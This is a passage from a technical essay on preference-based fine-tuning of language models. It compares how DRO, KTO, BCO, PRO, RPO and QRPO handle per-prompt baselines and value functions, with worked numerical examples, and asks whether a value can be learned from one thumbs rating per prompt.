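Minimizing the variance of reward − tau × log-ratio across responses to the same prompt requires no value network. The optimal policy makes this variance zero, because the expression then equals V* for every response. Estimating a variance takes at least two responses, so Tang and colleagues use this loss when a prompt has two or more and return to DRO's learned V when it has only one.

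DRO-P uses only one response per prompt and instead takes the variance across the batch, where every example has a different prompt, which changes the objective. If the easy and hard prompts from earlier are in the same batch, reward − tau × log-ratio under the optimal policy is 0.905 for a response to the easy prompt and 0.105 for a response to the hard one. Their variance is 0.16, so DRO-P penalizes the optimal policy for a real difference between the prompts. Reducing the penalty requires making the observed responses to easy prompts more likely and those to hard prompts less likely, regardless of their quality.

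In practice, DRO-P did not collapse, and it could beat the starting model. Richemond and colleagues call it "less competitive" than DRO-V but don't report how large the gap was. They take the result as evidence that a method needs both a policy and a value function.

In later papers, "DRO" does not always refer to DRO-V. *ShiQ* (2025), for example, uses the variance loss with no value network as its DRO baseline. A result against that version doesn't show how a learned V would have performed.

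### Is joint training unstable?

*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* gives instability as its main reason for dropping V. According to the paper, the policy and the value network depend on each other, so errors in V bias the policy, especially when the data come from a different distribution. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the instability.

The results that Richemond and colleagues report for DRO-V point the other way. They varied the learning rate on the 770-million-parameter model, first for both networks together and then for the value network alone, and measured win rates over the starting model:

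| Learning rate | Changed for both networks | Changed for V only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^−5 | 73.7% | 76.8% |
| 5 × 10^−5 | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| 1 × 10^−4 (default) | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| 5 × 10^−4 | 78.4% | 79.1% |

Changing V's learning rate fiftyfold moved the win rate by only 2.3 points. Higher rates helped slightly, though most of the differences between rates are about as large as the one-point standard deviation in the paper's main results. Tau mattered more, with a win rate of 78.9% at tau = 1, 76.6% at 5 and 70.5% at 0.1. The drop at 0.1 is consistent with errors in V hurting the policy, since the bound on that harm grows as tau shrinks. But a small tau also lets the policy drift further from the reference model, which could lower the win rate by itself.

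This is decent evidence that DRO-V doesn't need careful tuning, and weaker evidence that its training is stable. Richemond and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 2,000 steps and reported the one that did best against the starting model, so a run that peaked early and then got much worse would still look fine in the table. The weak effect of V's learning rate could mean either that V is easy to learn or that the policy trains well even with a poor V.

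Papers on related methods describe more specific problems. *DISA* (2026) points out that when both networks minimize the same squared gap, an error in the partition function goes directly into the policy's update, and no separate signal shows how accurate the partition function is. It therefore estimates the partition function beforehand and freezes it. *GFlowPO* (2026), which trains a model to write better prompts, reports that learning the log-partition function was unstable and uses a batch average instead.

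*GFlowRL* (2026) replaced the learned log-partition function in FlowRL's training procedure with new random numbers at each step, and the average score rose from 35.63 to 36.19. Since random numbers worked at least as well, the network that learns the function appears to contribute nothing.

FlowRL, however, trains on responses that the model has just written, where a baseline's contribution averages out to roughly zero, so a random baseline should do little harm beyond adding noise. Similarly, *DISA* observes that when the policy writes its own responses, the optimal policy remains a stationary point despite an error that depends only on the prompt. Substituting a random baseline when training on a fixed dataset of user ratings would be a much harder test, and it is the relevant one for DRO.

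Despite this result, the network may have learned which prompts are hard, even if the policy's update doesn't need that information. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) derives a formula that recovers a model's accuracy on each question from the optimal partition function, and uses the learned version of that function to estimate difficulty.

### A value for each step

DRO assigns one value to a prompt and treats the whole response as a single action. Direct Q-function optimization (DQO), from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, treats each token as an action. Its value network outputs a number for the prompt and for every partial response after it. The gap for one token is

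token's reward + V after the token − V before the token − beta × token's log-ratio

V is zero after the final token. If the whole response counts as one step, the gap is the same as DRO's, with beta in place of tau.

The extra values can help locate a mistake. In one example that Ji and colleagues chose, V fell from 0.67 to 0.10 when a model set up the wrong equations for a simple word problem. DQO can also use ratings of individual steps. Adding automatically generated step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on the GSM8K math problems from 64.5% to 65.0%, a gain too small to prove much.

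In their other experiments, DQO worked best when V learned from the reward that a response eventually received. Relying more heavily on the value network made the policy worse. The GSM8K score fell to 60.2% when part of the learning target came from V's own later predictions, with a setting of 0.95 instead of 1.

DQO also weights each response by how likely the current policy is to write it compared with the model that produced the data, and caps the weight at about 2.7. Without these weights in the policy's loss, the score was no higher than 58.7%. DRO's theorem doesn't require them, because every gap is zero at the exact optimum, so the weights make no difference there. Real training stops short of that point, so the weights determine how well the policy fits each response.

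## Other answers: measuring the baseline or designing it away

Four other methods avoid both KTO's drift estimate and DRO's value network. Binary classifier optimization (BCO) and proximalized preference optimization (PRO) change the loss so that one number can serve as the baseline for every prompt, and both can train on ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Reward partitioning optimization (RPO) and quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) keep DRO's squared loss, but they need extra responses to each prompt, which user feedback logs rarely contain.

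| Method | Baseline | Data needed for each prompt | Suits one thumbs rating per prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCO | Running midpoint between the scores of good and bad responses | One marked response | Yes |
| PRO | Zero, with marks of +½ and −½ | One marked response | Yes |
| RPO | Sum over the recorded responses | Several rated responses | No |
| QRPO | A known constant, with ranks in place of rewards | One response, plus scored samples from the reference model | No |

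### A classifier with a moving threshold

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat training on thumbs as a classification problem. A response's score is beta × log-ratio, and the policy learns to give thumbs-up responses higher scores than thumbs-down ones:

thumbs-up loss: −log σ(score − delta)

thumbs-down loss: −log σ(delta − score)

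The baseline, delta, is the midpoint between the average score of the good responses and the average score of the bad ones. BCO smooths it with a moving average during training. The midpoint gives both classes equal influence, unlike a plain average over the batch. If nine good responses score 3 and one bad response scores 1, the plain average is 2.8 but delta is 2.

The justification comes from DPO, whose loss for a good and a bad response to the same prompt is −log σ(good score − bad score). Jung and colleagues prove that the two classifier losses always add up to more than this, so reducing them also lowers a ceiling on DPO's loss. The proof takes one multiplication. Let a be the good score minus delta, and b be delta minus the bad score:

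(1 + e^−a) × (1 + e^−b) = 1 + e^−(a+b) + e^−a + e^−b

The logarithm of the left side is the classifier loss, and the logarithm of 1 + e^−(a+b) is DPO's loss. The last two terms make the classifier loss larger than DPO's, and their sum is smallest when delta is halfway between the two scores.

Suppose the good response scores 3 and the bad one scores 1. DPO's loss is only 0.13 because the good response scores higher. With delta at zero, the classifier loss is 1.36, almost all of it from the bad response, whose score is still positive. Raising delta to 2 cuts the classifier loss to 0.63 by subtracting the rise that both responses share.

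The best delta therefore differs from pair to pair, but it can't be determined from unpaired data, so BCO uses one value for all examples. The proof also assumes that the good and bad responses answer the same prompts. When they don't, BCO reweights the thumbs-down examples to compensate.

BCO's loss curve, like DPO's, flattens at only one end, so an example on the wrong side of delta keeps its full effect, even if the user clicked the wrong thumb. If 60% of users approve of a response, and both marks count equally, its loss is lowest when its score is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, above delta. KTO has no such stopping point, and neither does BCO when only one person has rated the response. That single mark keeps moving the score in the same direction, with less and less force.

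Jung and colleagues tested the shift on StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, using UltraFeedback scores for gpt-3.5-turbo responses, which they converted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Adding delta to a plain classifier raised the win rate against gpt-3.5-turbo slightly, from 12.2% to 13.8%, and adding reweighting raised it to 16.2%. On paired data, where reweighting is unnecessary, adding delta helped both StableLM and Mistral-7B on two datasets, and the result beat DPO in two of the four model-dataset combinations.

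### Centered marks and everything nobody rated

PRO rewrites DPO's loss instead of bounding it. Guo and colleagues prove that DPO's loss, averaged over all pairs of responses, has the same gradient as the sum of two simpler terms. The first term raises a response's log-probability if people prefer it to other responses more than half the time and lowers it if they prefer it less often, in proportion to how far that rate is from ½. The second penalizes any difference between two responses' log-ratios, without using preferences.

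The preference term handles one response at a time, so a thumbs rating can replace the comparison, with +½ for thumbs-up and −½ for thumbs-down. The penalty needs no ratings, so it can also cover unrated responses. DPO applies the penalty only to the two responses in each pair, which is why both can lose probability together.

Nobody can compute the penalty over every possible response, so PRO groups all the unobserved ones into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the observed responses. Guo and colleagues show that, with enough regularization, the optimal policy changes the probability of every unobserved response to a prompt by the same factor. It changes the probability of responses with above-average marks by a larger factor and that of responses with below-average marks by a smaller one. The factor for unobserved responses is PRO's baseline,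 and in theory it can differ by prompt.

With one marked response per prompt, the loss is

−beta × mark × log-probability + alpha × penalty(beta × log-ratio)

penalty(u) = −½ log σ(u) − ½ log σ(−u)

The penalty is lowest at a log-ratio of zero because zero is now the baseline. A long response might have a probability of 10^−30, so the unobserved responses have almost all the probability before and after an update, and their combined log-ratio stays close to zero. Guo and colleagues set this combined log-ratio to exactly zero in all their reported experiments.

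Alpha determines how far an example pushes its log-ratio. At the paper's default alpha of 2.5, a thumbs-up example stops pushing when σ(beta × log-ratio) reaches 0.5 + 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.7, which is a log-ratio of about 8.5 if beta is 0.1. A thumbs-down example stops at about −8.5. If alpha is 1 or less, neither kind of example ever stops. Developers should use the loss in the paper's main text, because the appendix version also multiplies the penalty by beta. With beta at 0.003, a value used in the experiments, the penalty would then be far too weak to stop any example.

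PRO's general loss centers the marks by subtracting the prompt's average mark from each one, which would always give zero for a prompt with only one response. The one-response version instead uses the raw mark of +½ or −½, which puts the dividing line in the same place for every prompt. Like KTO and BCO, it therefore has a shared baseline.

Guo and colleagues used PRO to train a finetuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, with the pairs split into single good and bad marks. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a language model as judge, the model's length-adjusted win rate was 20.5%, against 18.4% for DPO and 17.4% for KTO, each at its best beta. PRO's version for pairs scored 20.2%, so splitting the pairs did not lower the score on this test.

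### Adding up the recorded responses

RPO keeps DRO's target for the log-ratio but replaces the value network with a calculation. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* groups the dataset by prompt and computes

estimated Z = sum over the recorded responses of (reference probability × exp(reward / tau))

estimated V = tau × log(estimated Z)

loss = ½ × average of (log-ratio − (reward − estimated V) / tau)²

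The estimate stays fixed throughout training, so the policy has no second network to wait for or be misled by.

However, the sum equals Z only if the dataset contains every response the reference model could write. The easy prompt from earlier, with its two possible responses, meets this condition, and the formula gives the correct V* of 0.905. If each of the two responses instead had a probability of 1%, and responses missing from the data had the other 98%, the estimate would fall to −3.0. The target probabilities would still be 55% and 45%, which leaves nothing for the missing responses.

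For realistic text, the error is very large. If the recorded responses have probabilities near 10^−30, the estimated V is about −69 at tau = 1, and each response gets a target log-ratio of roughly +69. Switching a rating from thumbs-down to thumbs-up changes that target by only 1, so RPO comes close to imitating the whole dataset. With one response per prompt, the target doesn't depend on the rating at all.

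Averaging over responses sampled from the reference model would avoid this error, because sampling already accounts for how likely each response is. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* acknowledges a milder form of the problem, that the estimate may be inaccurate when a prompt has few or poor responses.

The paper introduces RPO as a method for thumbs-style feedback but tests it on UltraFeedback's numeric scores. With Flan-T5 models of 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters, RPO beat a supervised baseline on 83% to 84% of prompts when judged by a Mistral model and on 64% to 73% when judged by a Llama model. UltraFeedback includes responses by gpt-3.5-turbo and other models much stronger than the Flan-T5 models, so imitating those responses could by itself explain much of the gain.

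### Ranks in place of rewards

QRPO changes the reward so that the developer knows V* before training starts. Matrenok and colleagues replace each response's reward with its rank, the share of the reference model's own responses to the prompt that score no higher. A response that matches or beats 90% of them has a rank of 0.9 on an easy prompt and on a hard one. If ties are rare, the reference model's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Averaging exp(rank / tau) over that range gives an exact partition function:

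Z = tau × (e^(1/tau) − 1)

loss = average of (rank − tau × log Z − tau × log-ratio)²

The baseline, tau × log Z, is the same for every prompt. At tau = 0.1 it is 0.77, so only responses in the reference model's top 23% have a positive target log-ratio. The resulting optimal policy is roughly equivalent to sampling 11 responses (1 / tau + 1) from the reference model and keeping the best.

Prompt difficulty now affects the rank instead of the baseline. The developer has to measure the rank by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring each with a reward model or an automatic test. For typical reward-model scores, this is far easier than estimating Z directly. With ten samples, the standard error of a rank is at most 0.16.

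Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 samples per prompt. With one sample, the rank can only be 0 or 1, so each training response is in effect compared with one that the model wrote. A single sample was enough on Magpie-Air, a dataset of responses from a stronger model, because most of those responses ranked near the top. More samples helped when the training responses came from the reference model.

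Thumbs data alone cannot supply these ranks, because no user has rated the sampled responses. A developer could train a reward model on the thumbs data and score the samples with it, but that requires the separate reward model that KTO and DRO were meant to avoid.

QRPO raised the average test pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LeetCode programming problems from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO raised it to 30.2%. When trained on UltraFeedback, the same Llama model scored 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with QRPO and 47.0% with SimPO, a DPO variant that adjusts for length. With Mistral-7B, QRPO and SimPO scored about the same. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models for each method but did not test KTO or DRO.

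Good responses can become less likely even when the baseline is exact. The preferred responses in one dataset had an average rank of 0.91. Their probability rose at tau = 0.1, where the baseline is 0.77, but fell at tau = 0.01, where it is 0.95. Some of the best chat scores still came from very small values of tau, in runs that improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply.

Ranks also discard information about how much better one response is than another. Once the policy is much better than the reference model, nearly all its responses rank near 1, so the developer has to update the reference model and measure again.

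### What ties do to the ranks

QRPO's formula for Z requires evenly spread ranks, but good-or-bad marks produce only two ranks. Suppose an automatic checker marks 10% of the reference model's responses to a prompt as good. Every good response then has a rank of 1, and every bad response has a rank of 0.9 because 90% of the responses score no higher. At tau = 0.1 the standard baseline is 0.77, so the bad responses get a target log-ratio of +1.3, and training makes them more likely.

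Matrenok and colleagues give a separate procedure for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values. The developer estimates how often each value occurs on the prompt and computes Z from those shares. For this prompt,

Z = 0.1 × e^(1/tau) + 0.9 × e^(0.9/tau)

which puts the baseline at 0.916. The target log-ratios become +0.84 for a good response and −0.16 for a bad one, so the directions are right again. But Z now depends on the prompt and has to come from samples, which removes QRPO's main advantage. Matrenok and colleagues include the procedure for completeness and leave open how its noise compares with that of estimating Z from the original rewards.

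The ranks also distort the difference between good and bad responses. The gap between their ranks equals the share of good responses, so it is 0.1 on this prompt and 0.9 on a prompt where 90% are good. A rare success on a hard prompt therefore counts for much less than a rare failure on an easy one. Counting only half of the tied responses would make the gap 0.5 on every prompt, though Z would still vary.

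### Measuring the success rate directly

If rewards are strictly 0 or 1, ranking them is unnecessary. The definition of V* reduces to

V* = tau × log(1 − p + p × e^(1/tau))

where p is the share of the reference model's responses that are good. *Beyond Normalization*, which runs a related formula in reverse, extends it to other pairs of rewards, such as −1 and +1.

Measuring p is practical for mathematics or code, where a program can check any number of sampled answers, but not for user approval. It works worst on hard prompts. With tau at 0.1 and a success rate of 1%, V* is 0.54, but about 90% of the time ten samples will contain no success and give an estimate of zero.

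Methods that sample groups of responses during training can use a cruder measure. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) uses a quantile of the rewards in each group as the baseline. With binary rewards, this baseline can only be 0 or 1, and a setting, K, determines the success rate at which it switches. If K is 0.4, the baseline is 0 on prompts with a success rate of up to 60%, so only successes change the policy. Above 60%, the baseline is 1 and only failures change the policy. The method needs at least two responses per prompt.

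*Learning When to Think* (November 2026) trains models that handle images and text to choose between fast and slow reasoning. It scores every response in a prepared bank, so it also needs more than a log of single ratings. The paper also describes BOLT, a method for answers that are checked automatically. BOLT fits the policy to the optimal policy by minimizing the forward KL divergence. In general, this amounts to imitating responses sampled from the reference model, with each weighted in proportion to exp(reward / tau) / Z.

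In this kind of loss, Z affects only how much each prompt counts. With exact rewards and a sufficiently flexible policy, leaving Z out does not change the best policy for any prompt, so one response per prompt is enough in principle. But every weight is positive, so the policy also imitates bad responses, though less strongly. At tau = 1, a thumbs-up counts 2.7 times as much as a thumbs-down. At tau = 0.1, it counts 22,000 times as much, which makes the method practically the same as supervised finetuning on the responses users liked.

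## Does the baseline need to change from prompt to prompt?

DRO's baseline, V, needs to change from prompt to prompt when approval rates differ much, because V can affect the direction of an update as well as its size. KTO's baseline, z0, hardly needs to change, because it affects only the size. For the same reason, z0 can't correct for the difference between easy and hard prompts, even if each prompt has its own z0.

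### What each baseline does to an update

Both methods multiply the gradient of a response's log-probability by a number, called the push here. The response becomes more likely if the push is positive and less likely if it is negative.

KTO: push = mark × class weight × beta × slope

DRO-V: push = reward − V − tau × log-ratio

KTO's mark is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The slope of the S-shaped curve is 0.25 at z0 and smaller on either side, but never negative, so only the mark can change the direction of the update. z0 affects only the update's size, and Ethayarajh and colleagues write that it "exists purely to control the loss saturation."

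In DRO-V, the same thumbs-up can raise or lower a response's probability. On the easy prompt from earlier, where V* is 0.905, it lowers the probability once the log-ratio passes +0.095.

KTO also tolerates a badly placed z0. With beta at 0.1, an error of 5 in z0 shrinks the gradient for a response at the correct reference point by about 6%, and an error of 10 shrinks it by about 21%. The reduction is the same for a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. A separate z0 for each prompt would therefore change how much each prompt counts in training, but it would not make a thumbs-up on an easy prompt count for less than a thumbs-down on the same prompt.

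### The first training step

Before the first update, every log-ratio is zero, and so is z0. The V that best fits the data is then the average approval on each prompt, 0.9 on the easy prompt and 0.1 on the hard one. The table shows the average push on each response over many users' ratings. For KTO, it uses equal class weights and leaves out the common factor of beta × 0.25.

| Prompt | Users who approve | KTO | DRO, fitted V | DRO, V = 0.5 on both prompts |
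|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Easy | 80% | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Hard | 20% | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Hard | 0% | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

For the 80% response, the average push under KTO is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6. With a fitted V, each thumbs-up on the easy prompt pushes by only +0.1 and each thumbs-down by −0.9, so the average is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1. On the hard prompt, each thumbs-up pushes by +0.9 and each thumbs-down by only −0.1. DRO therefore gives the most weight to ratings that are unusual for the prompt, while KTO weights all ratings equally.

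DRO with a constant V of 0.5 gives half of KTO's numbers, because subtracting 0.5 from a reward of 1 or 0 leaves +½ or −½. At this first step, KTO therefore behaves like DRO with an assumed approval rate of 50% on every prompt. The 50% comes from the marks of +1 and −1, not from z0. Changing the class weights changes this rate by the same amount on every prompt.

### Where the shared push goes

If each prompt has only two possible responses, equally common in the data, all three methods shift probability toward the better response, even though two of KTO's four pushes have the opposite sign from those of DRO with a fitted V. The two probabilities must sum to one, so only the difference between the two pushes matters. On both the easy and the hard prompt, this difference favors the better response by 0.4 for KTO and 0.2 for both versions of DRO.

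The baseline matters more when the model can write other responses. Suppose each rated response has a probability of 1%, and responses that nobody has rated share the remaining 98%. In a simple model with an adjustable score for each response, the average push on a prompt determines whether the rated responses gain or lose probability as a group:

| Method | Average push, easy prompt | Average push, hard prompt |
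|---|---|---|
| KTO | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| DRO, V = 0.5 on both prompts | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| DRO, fitted V | 0 | 0 |

On the easy prompt, KTO makes both rated responses more likely and the unrated ones less likely. On the hard prompt, it makes both rated responses less likely, and the lost probability goes to the unrated ones. With a fitted V, probability moves from the worse rated response to the better one, and the total probability of the unrated responses stays at 98%.

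Whether the shared push does harm depends on how good the unrated responses are. If the rated responses are a fair sample of what the reference model writes, the unrated ones are about as good on average, and moving probability between the two groups uses up some of the allowed drift without improving anything. If a better model wrote the rated responses, imitating them is useful, and a fitted V removes this useful pull along with the harmful ones. On a hard prompt, a push toward unrated text could help or hurt, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

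### Training past the first step

With only two possible responses, a constant V of 0.5 does little harm. DRO gives the better response 53.6% of the time on the easy prompt and 58.0% on the hard one, instead of 55.0%.

With the unrated responses included, the same constant V changes the outcome much more. DRO's loss falls to zero when training multiplies the probabilities of the two responses to the easy prompt by 1.65 and 1.35, and those of the two responses to the hard prompt by 0.74 and 0.61. If the unrated responses are as good on average as the rated ones, V* is about 0.9 for the easy prompt and 0.1 for the hard one, and the correct factors are about 1.1 and 0.9 on both prompts. The loss is zero in either case, so a developer watching it would see no sign of a problem.

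At the optimal policy, reward − tau × log-ratio equals V* for every response to a prompt, so a different baseline V leaves a push of V* − V on each response. With V at 0.5, the push is +0.405 on the easy prompt and −0.395 on the hard one.

Cao and colleagues found that lowering the baseline by a constant adds some imitation of the data, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) derives the same result for a similar update. A shared baseline therefore pushes the model to imitate the logged responses on easy prompts, where V* is above the baseline, and to avoid them on hard prompts, where V* is below it. The small reduction that Cao and colleagues recommend is safer because it adds imitation on every prompt.

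### Does KTO assume a constant partition function?

Richemond and colleagues write that KTO "assumes a constant partition function Z for each prompt of the batch," and they list a uniform value function among the simplifying assumptions that DRO avoids. If they mean z0, they are mistaken, because z0 estimates a KL divergence, and Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves call the log Z term in the optimal policy "input-specific."

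V* depends mainly on how good the responses to a prompt are, while the optimal policy's KL divergence depends on how much they differ in quality, which is why the divergence is about 0.005 on both example prompts. On a third prompt, with one response that everyone likes and another that nobody likes, V* would be 0.62 and the KL divergence 0.11. The right z0 therefore varies by prompt, but at a beta of 0.1, a difference of about 0.1 has almost no effect on training. The divergences can be much larger for real text, where a log-ratio adds up over hundreds of tokens, but even an error of 10 in z0 shrinks the gradient by only about a fifth.

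The objection makes more sense when applied to KTO's marks. Fixed marks of +1 and −1 have the same effect at the start of training as assuming that every prompt has the same approval rate, which is close to what Richemond and colleagues object to. The fix would be to adjust the marks for each prompt, because adjusting z0 would not solve the problem.

The DRO paper's analysis also limits how serious the problem is. It bounds the harm that an error in V can do, then considers the best single value for all prompts, which is the average of the best-fitting V over the prompts. DRO still recovers the optimal policy with this constant if the correct value is the same on every prompt. In the two-prompt example, the best constant at the optimum is 0.505, which is wrong by 0.4 on both prompts. If approval instead ranged from 45% to 55%, a constant of 0.5 would be wrong by at most about 0.05.

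Ethayarajh and colleagues got good results with KTO, but they mostly trained on preference pairs, each split into one good and one bad example. Every prompt therefore had an approval rate of exactly 50%, and the shared push was zero at the start. In some experiments they kept only one response per prompt, or discarded up to 90% of the good examples at random. Both changes removed the pairing, but neither made approval depend on how easy the prompt was. Real thumbs data can have this dependence, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well KTO works on such data.

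### One value per batch

Richemond and colleagues ran the closest experimental test as part of their 10,000-step comparison of separate and shared networks. For each design, they also replaced DRO-V's varying values with one value per batch of 32 examples.

| Networks | Win rate over starting model, one value per batch | Win rate over starting model, multiple values | Multiple values against one |
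|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 72.1% | 76.6% | 54.9% |
| One shared | 57.6% | 55.5% | 45.2% |

The paper gives no error bars for the ablation, but its main results have a standard deviation of about one point across sets of test prompts. The 4.5-point gain with two networks is therefore probably real for these particular models, though results could vary more across training runs.

With one shared network, the order reverses, and the single value wins 54.8% of direct comparisons. The shared design worked poorly anyway, so this is weak evidence against varying the value by prompt, but it suggests that a bad value for each prompt can be worse than a single value for the whole batch.

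The paper is also inconsistent about how the baseline varied in the better version. The main text contrasts a single value per batch with "a value per token," while in the appendix the question is whether V depends on the prompt. If the network gave a value for each token, some of the gain may have come from tracking progress through a response. Richemond and colleagues do not explain how they computed the single value, so the 4.5 points are only a rough estimate of what a prompt-dependent baseline adds.

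DRO-V kept most of its improvement over the starting model when it used a single value for every prompt. This single-value version's 72.1% is still higher than the 67.5% that Richemond and colleagues report for KTO at its best setting, with a default run four times as long. The two methods differ in many ways besides the baseline; for example, DRO used numeric scores where KTO used good or bad marks. The comparison still suggests that a prompt-dependent baseline accounts for only part of DRO's lead in that paper.

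### Evidence from reasoning models

Research since 2025 on training with fixed or outdated responses has mostly tested how high the baseline should be, rather than whether it should vary by prompt. Most of it uses math problems, where a program can mark answers as right or wrong.

In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on its own solutions to math problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. They used no KL penalty and subtracted the same baseline from every reward. They prove that, without the penalty, a negative baseline pulls the policy toward the data and a positive one pushes it away.

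One paper tested different baselines on two sets of 50,000 solutions to GSM8K problems, one 10% correct and the other 50% correct. A higher baseline reduces the weight of correct solutions and increases that of incorrect ones. Accuracy peaked when correct solutions had about 10% to 20% of the total weight. By the paper's formula, this range corresponds to a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8 for the half-correct set, whose average reward is 0. Using the average reward as the baseline always gives correct solutions half of the weight, well above the best range.

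*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) provides evidence for the opposite conclusion. It tests AsymRE, a method from Meta that sets the baseline below the average reward for each prompt's group of responses. AsymRE averaged 48.4 on seven math benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO, a standard method that uses the group average as its baseline. AsymRE scored higher than GRPO on MATH500 (79.2 versus 70.2) but lower on the 2025 AIME, a much harder competition (14.2 versus 18.5).

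The conflict may come from how the methods treat bad responses. Le Roux and colleagues shrink the update from an incorrect solution as the policy becomes less likely to write it, so a high baseline can't drive its probability down without limit. AsymRE relies on the lower baseline to limit the influence of bad responses. The average reward was not the best baseline in either experiment, so even a perfect estimate of a prompt's approval rate might not give the best model. Neither experiment compares a shared baseline with a prompt-dependent one while keeping everything else the same.

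### When a shared baseline may be preferable

A prompt-dependent baseline makes the hard prompt's 20% response more likely. This is correct under the standard objective, but some developers may prefer never to reinforce a response below some minimum quality.

CoRPO, a 2025 method by Garg and Venkatesh, combines the two kinds of baseline. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), its baseline is either the average reward of a prompt's responses or a minimum acceptable reward, whichever is higher. With a minimum of 0.5, the easy prompt would keep its baseline of 0.9 and the hard prompt would get 0.5. The pushes on the two hard responses would then be −0.3 and −0.5, the same as with a constant V. The drawback is also the same, since the probability these responses lose has to go to responses that nobody has rated.

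Estimation error is the other reason to share a baseline. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that an average over a small group of responses is a noisy baseline, and that learned value networks are unstable and require a lot of compute. When a program can check answers, developers can reduce the noise by sampling more answers in advance. *BASIS* (2026) does this before reinforcement learning and reports that it adds well below 5% to training time when several experiments reuse the samples.

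A separate baseline for each prompt is worth having when the noise in estimating it is smaller than the shared baseline's error. On a prompt with 90% approval, a shared baseline of 0.5 is off by 0.4, while the average of eight independent ratings has a standard error of only about 0.11. On a prompt with 55% approval, the shared baseline is off by only 0.05, while the standard error of eight ratings is about 0.18. It would take about 100 ratings of that prompt to estimate its approval rate as accurately as the shared baseline does.

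## Can a value be learned from one response per prompt?

Most prompts in a feedback log appear once, with one response and one rating. A value network could still learn a useful baseline from such a log by generalizing across similar prompts, but DRO's loss doesn't guarantee that it will. KTO doesn't learn a value function, and it performed only slightly worse when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it on one response per prompt. No one appears to have published the same test for DRO.

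### Many ways to reach zero loss

DRO minimizes the square of the gap, reward − V − tau × log-ratio. Suppose a prompt appears once in the log, with a thumbs-up, and tau is 1. Each row of this table makes the gap exactly zero:

| V | Log-ratio | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | falls to 0.37 times its old value |
| 1 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0.905 | +0.095 | rises to 1.10 times |
| 0 | +1 | rises to 2.72 times |

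If this is the easy prompt from earlier and the response is the one everybody likes, the row with V = 0.905 is correct, but every row has the same loss.

The row with V at 1 is the most troubling because its solution extends to the whole log. If V is 1 on every prompt with a thumbs-up and 0 on every prompt with a thumbs-down, the loss is zero with the policy unchanged, so the model has learned nothing. Any other policy can also reach zero loss, as long as V equals reward − tau × log-ratio on each prompt. The best-fitting V in Proposition 1 reduces to this expression when there is only one response to average over.

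Theorem 1 can't rule out these false solutions because it requires the data to include every response the reference model can write, and here the data include only one per prompt. If the recorded response gains or loses probability, the unrecorded ones can make up the difference. More data would improve coverage if the same prompts came up again, but new users mostly bring new prompts, so a larger log mainly adds more prompts with one response each.

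A second response to the same prompt would help a great deal. V would still be undetermined, but it would cancel, as it does in DPO, so the policy would have to separate the two responses by the right amount.

### What training does with the freedom

Gradient descent ends at one of these solutions. In the extreme case, V and the log-ratio can be adjusted separately for every prompt. Suppose V starts at 0.5. Both move in proportion to the gap until it closes, so each covers a share of the gap proportional to its learning speed. At equal speeds, a thumbs-up ends with V at 0.75 and a log-ratio of +0.25, and a thumbs-down ends with V at 0.25 and a log-ratio of −0.25. If V learns nine times as fast, the log-ratios are only +0.05 and −0.05.

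The policy does change, but the direction depends only on the rating, as it would with a constant baseline of 0.5. A value network that memorizes ratings therefore adds computation only to give the same direction as a shared baseline, with a weaker update. Richemond and colleagues found that raising V's learning rate helped slightly. With one response per prompt it could hurt instead, since a faster V would close more of the gap before the policy learns from it.

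### The defence: similar prompts share a value

Having only one rating per prompt does not by itself prevent V from being learned, because V is trained by regression, and regression data usually has only one label per input. For example, a model of house prices can learn what a house of a certain size usually costs even if each house in the data was sold only once.

Suppose 100 users each ask a different question about converting units, and 90 of them approve of the answer. A network that doesn't yet distinguish these questions will learn a value V of about 0.9 for all of them. The standard error of that average is 0.03, compared with 0.11 for eight ratings of a single prompt with the same approval rate. A thumbs-up then leaves a gap of +0.1 and a thumbs-down a gap of −0.9. The network in effect treats the 100 prompts with one response each as one prompt with 100 responses, which is much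 closer to the coverage that the theorem assumes.

The network is also likely to learn typical approval before individual ratings, because weights that affect all 100 questions get a consistent signal 100 times in each pass over the data, while whatever lets it recognize one question gets its signal once. During the first pass, V has to predict each rating before training on it, so it can't have memorized the answer.

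Memorization that comes later is less harmful than memorization from the start. Once V matches the individual ratings, the gaps between them close and the policy mostly stops changing, but it keeps what it learned while V was still a sensible average. The main harm is the loss of signal from further training.

### What the defence needs

The value network has to be flexible enough to learn that some kinds of question are harder to answer well, but not so flexible that it memorizes each rating. A small network on top of a language model's existing features is one compromise. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a three-layer network of this kind in the simplified PPO that they compared with DPO. They stopped its gradient from reaching the policy because letting it through made the results worse. This was a practical fix for a different method, but it suggests that a value network doesn't need to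 change the policy's features.

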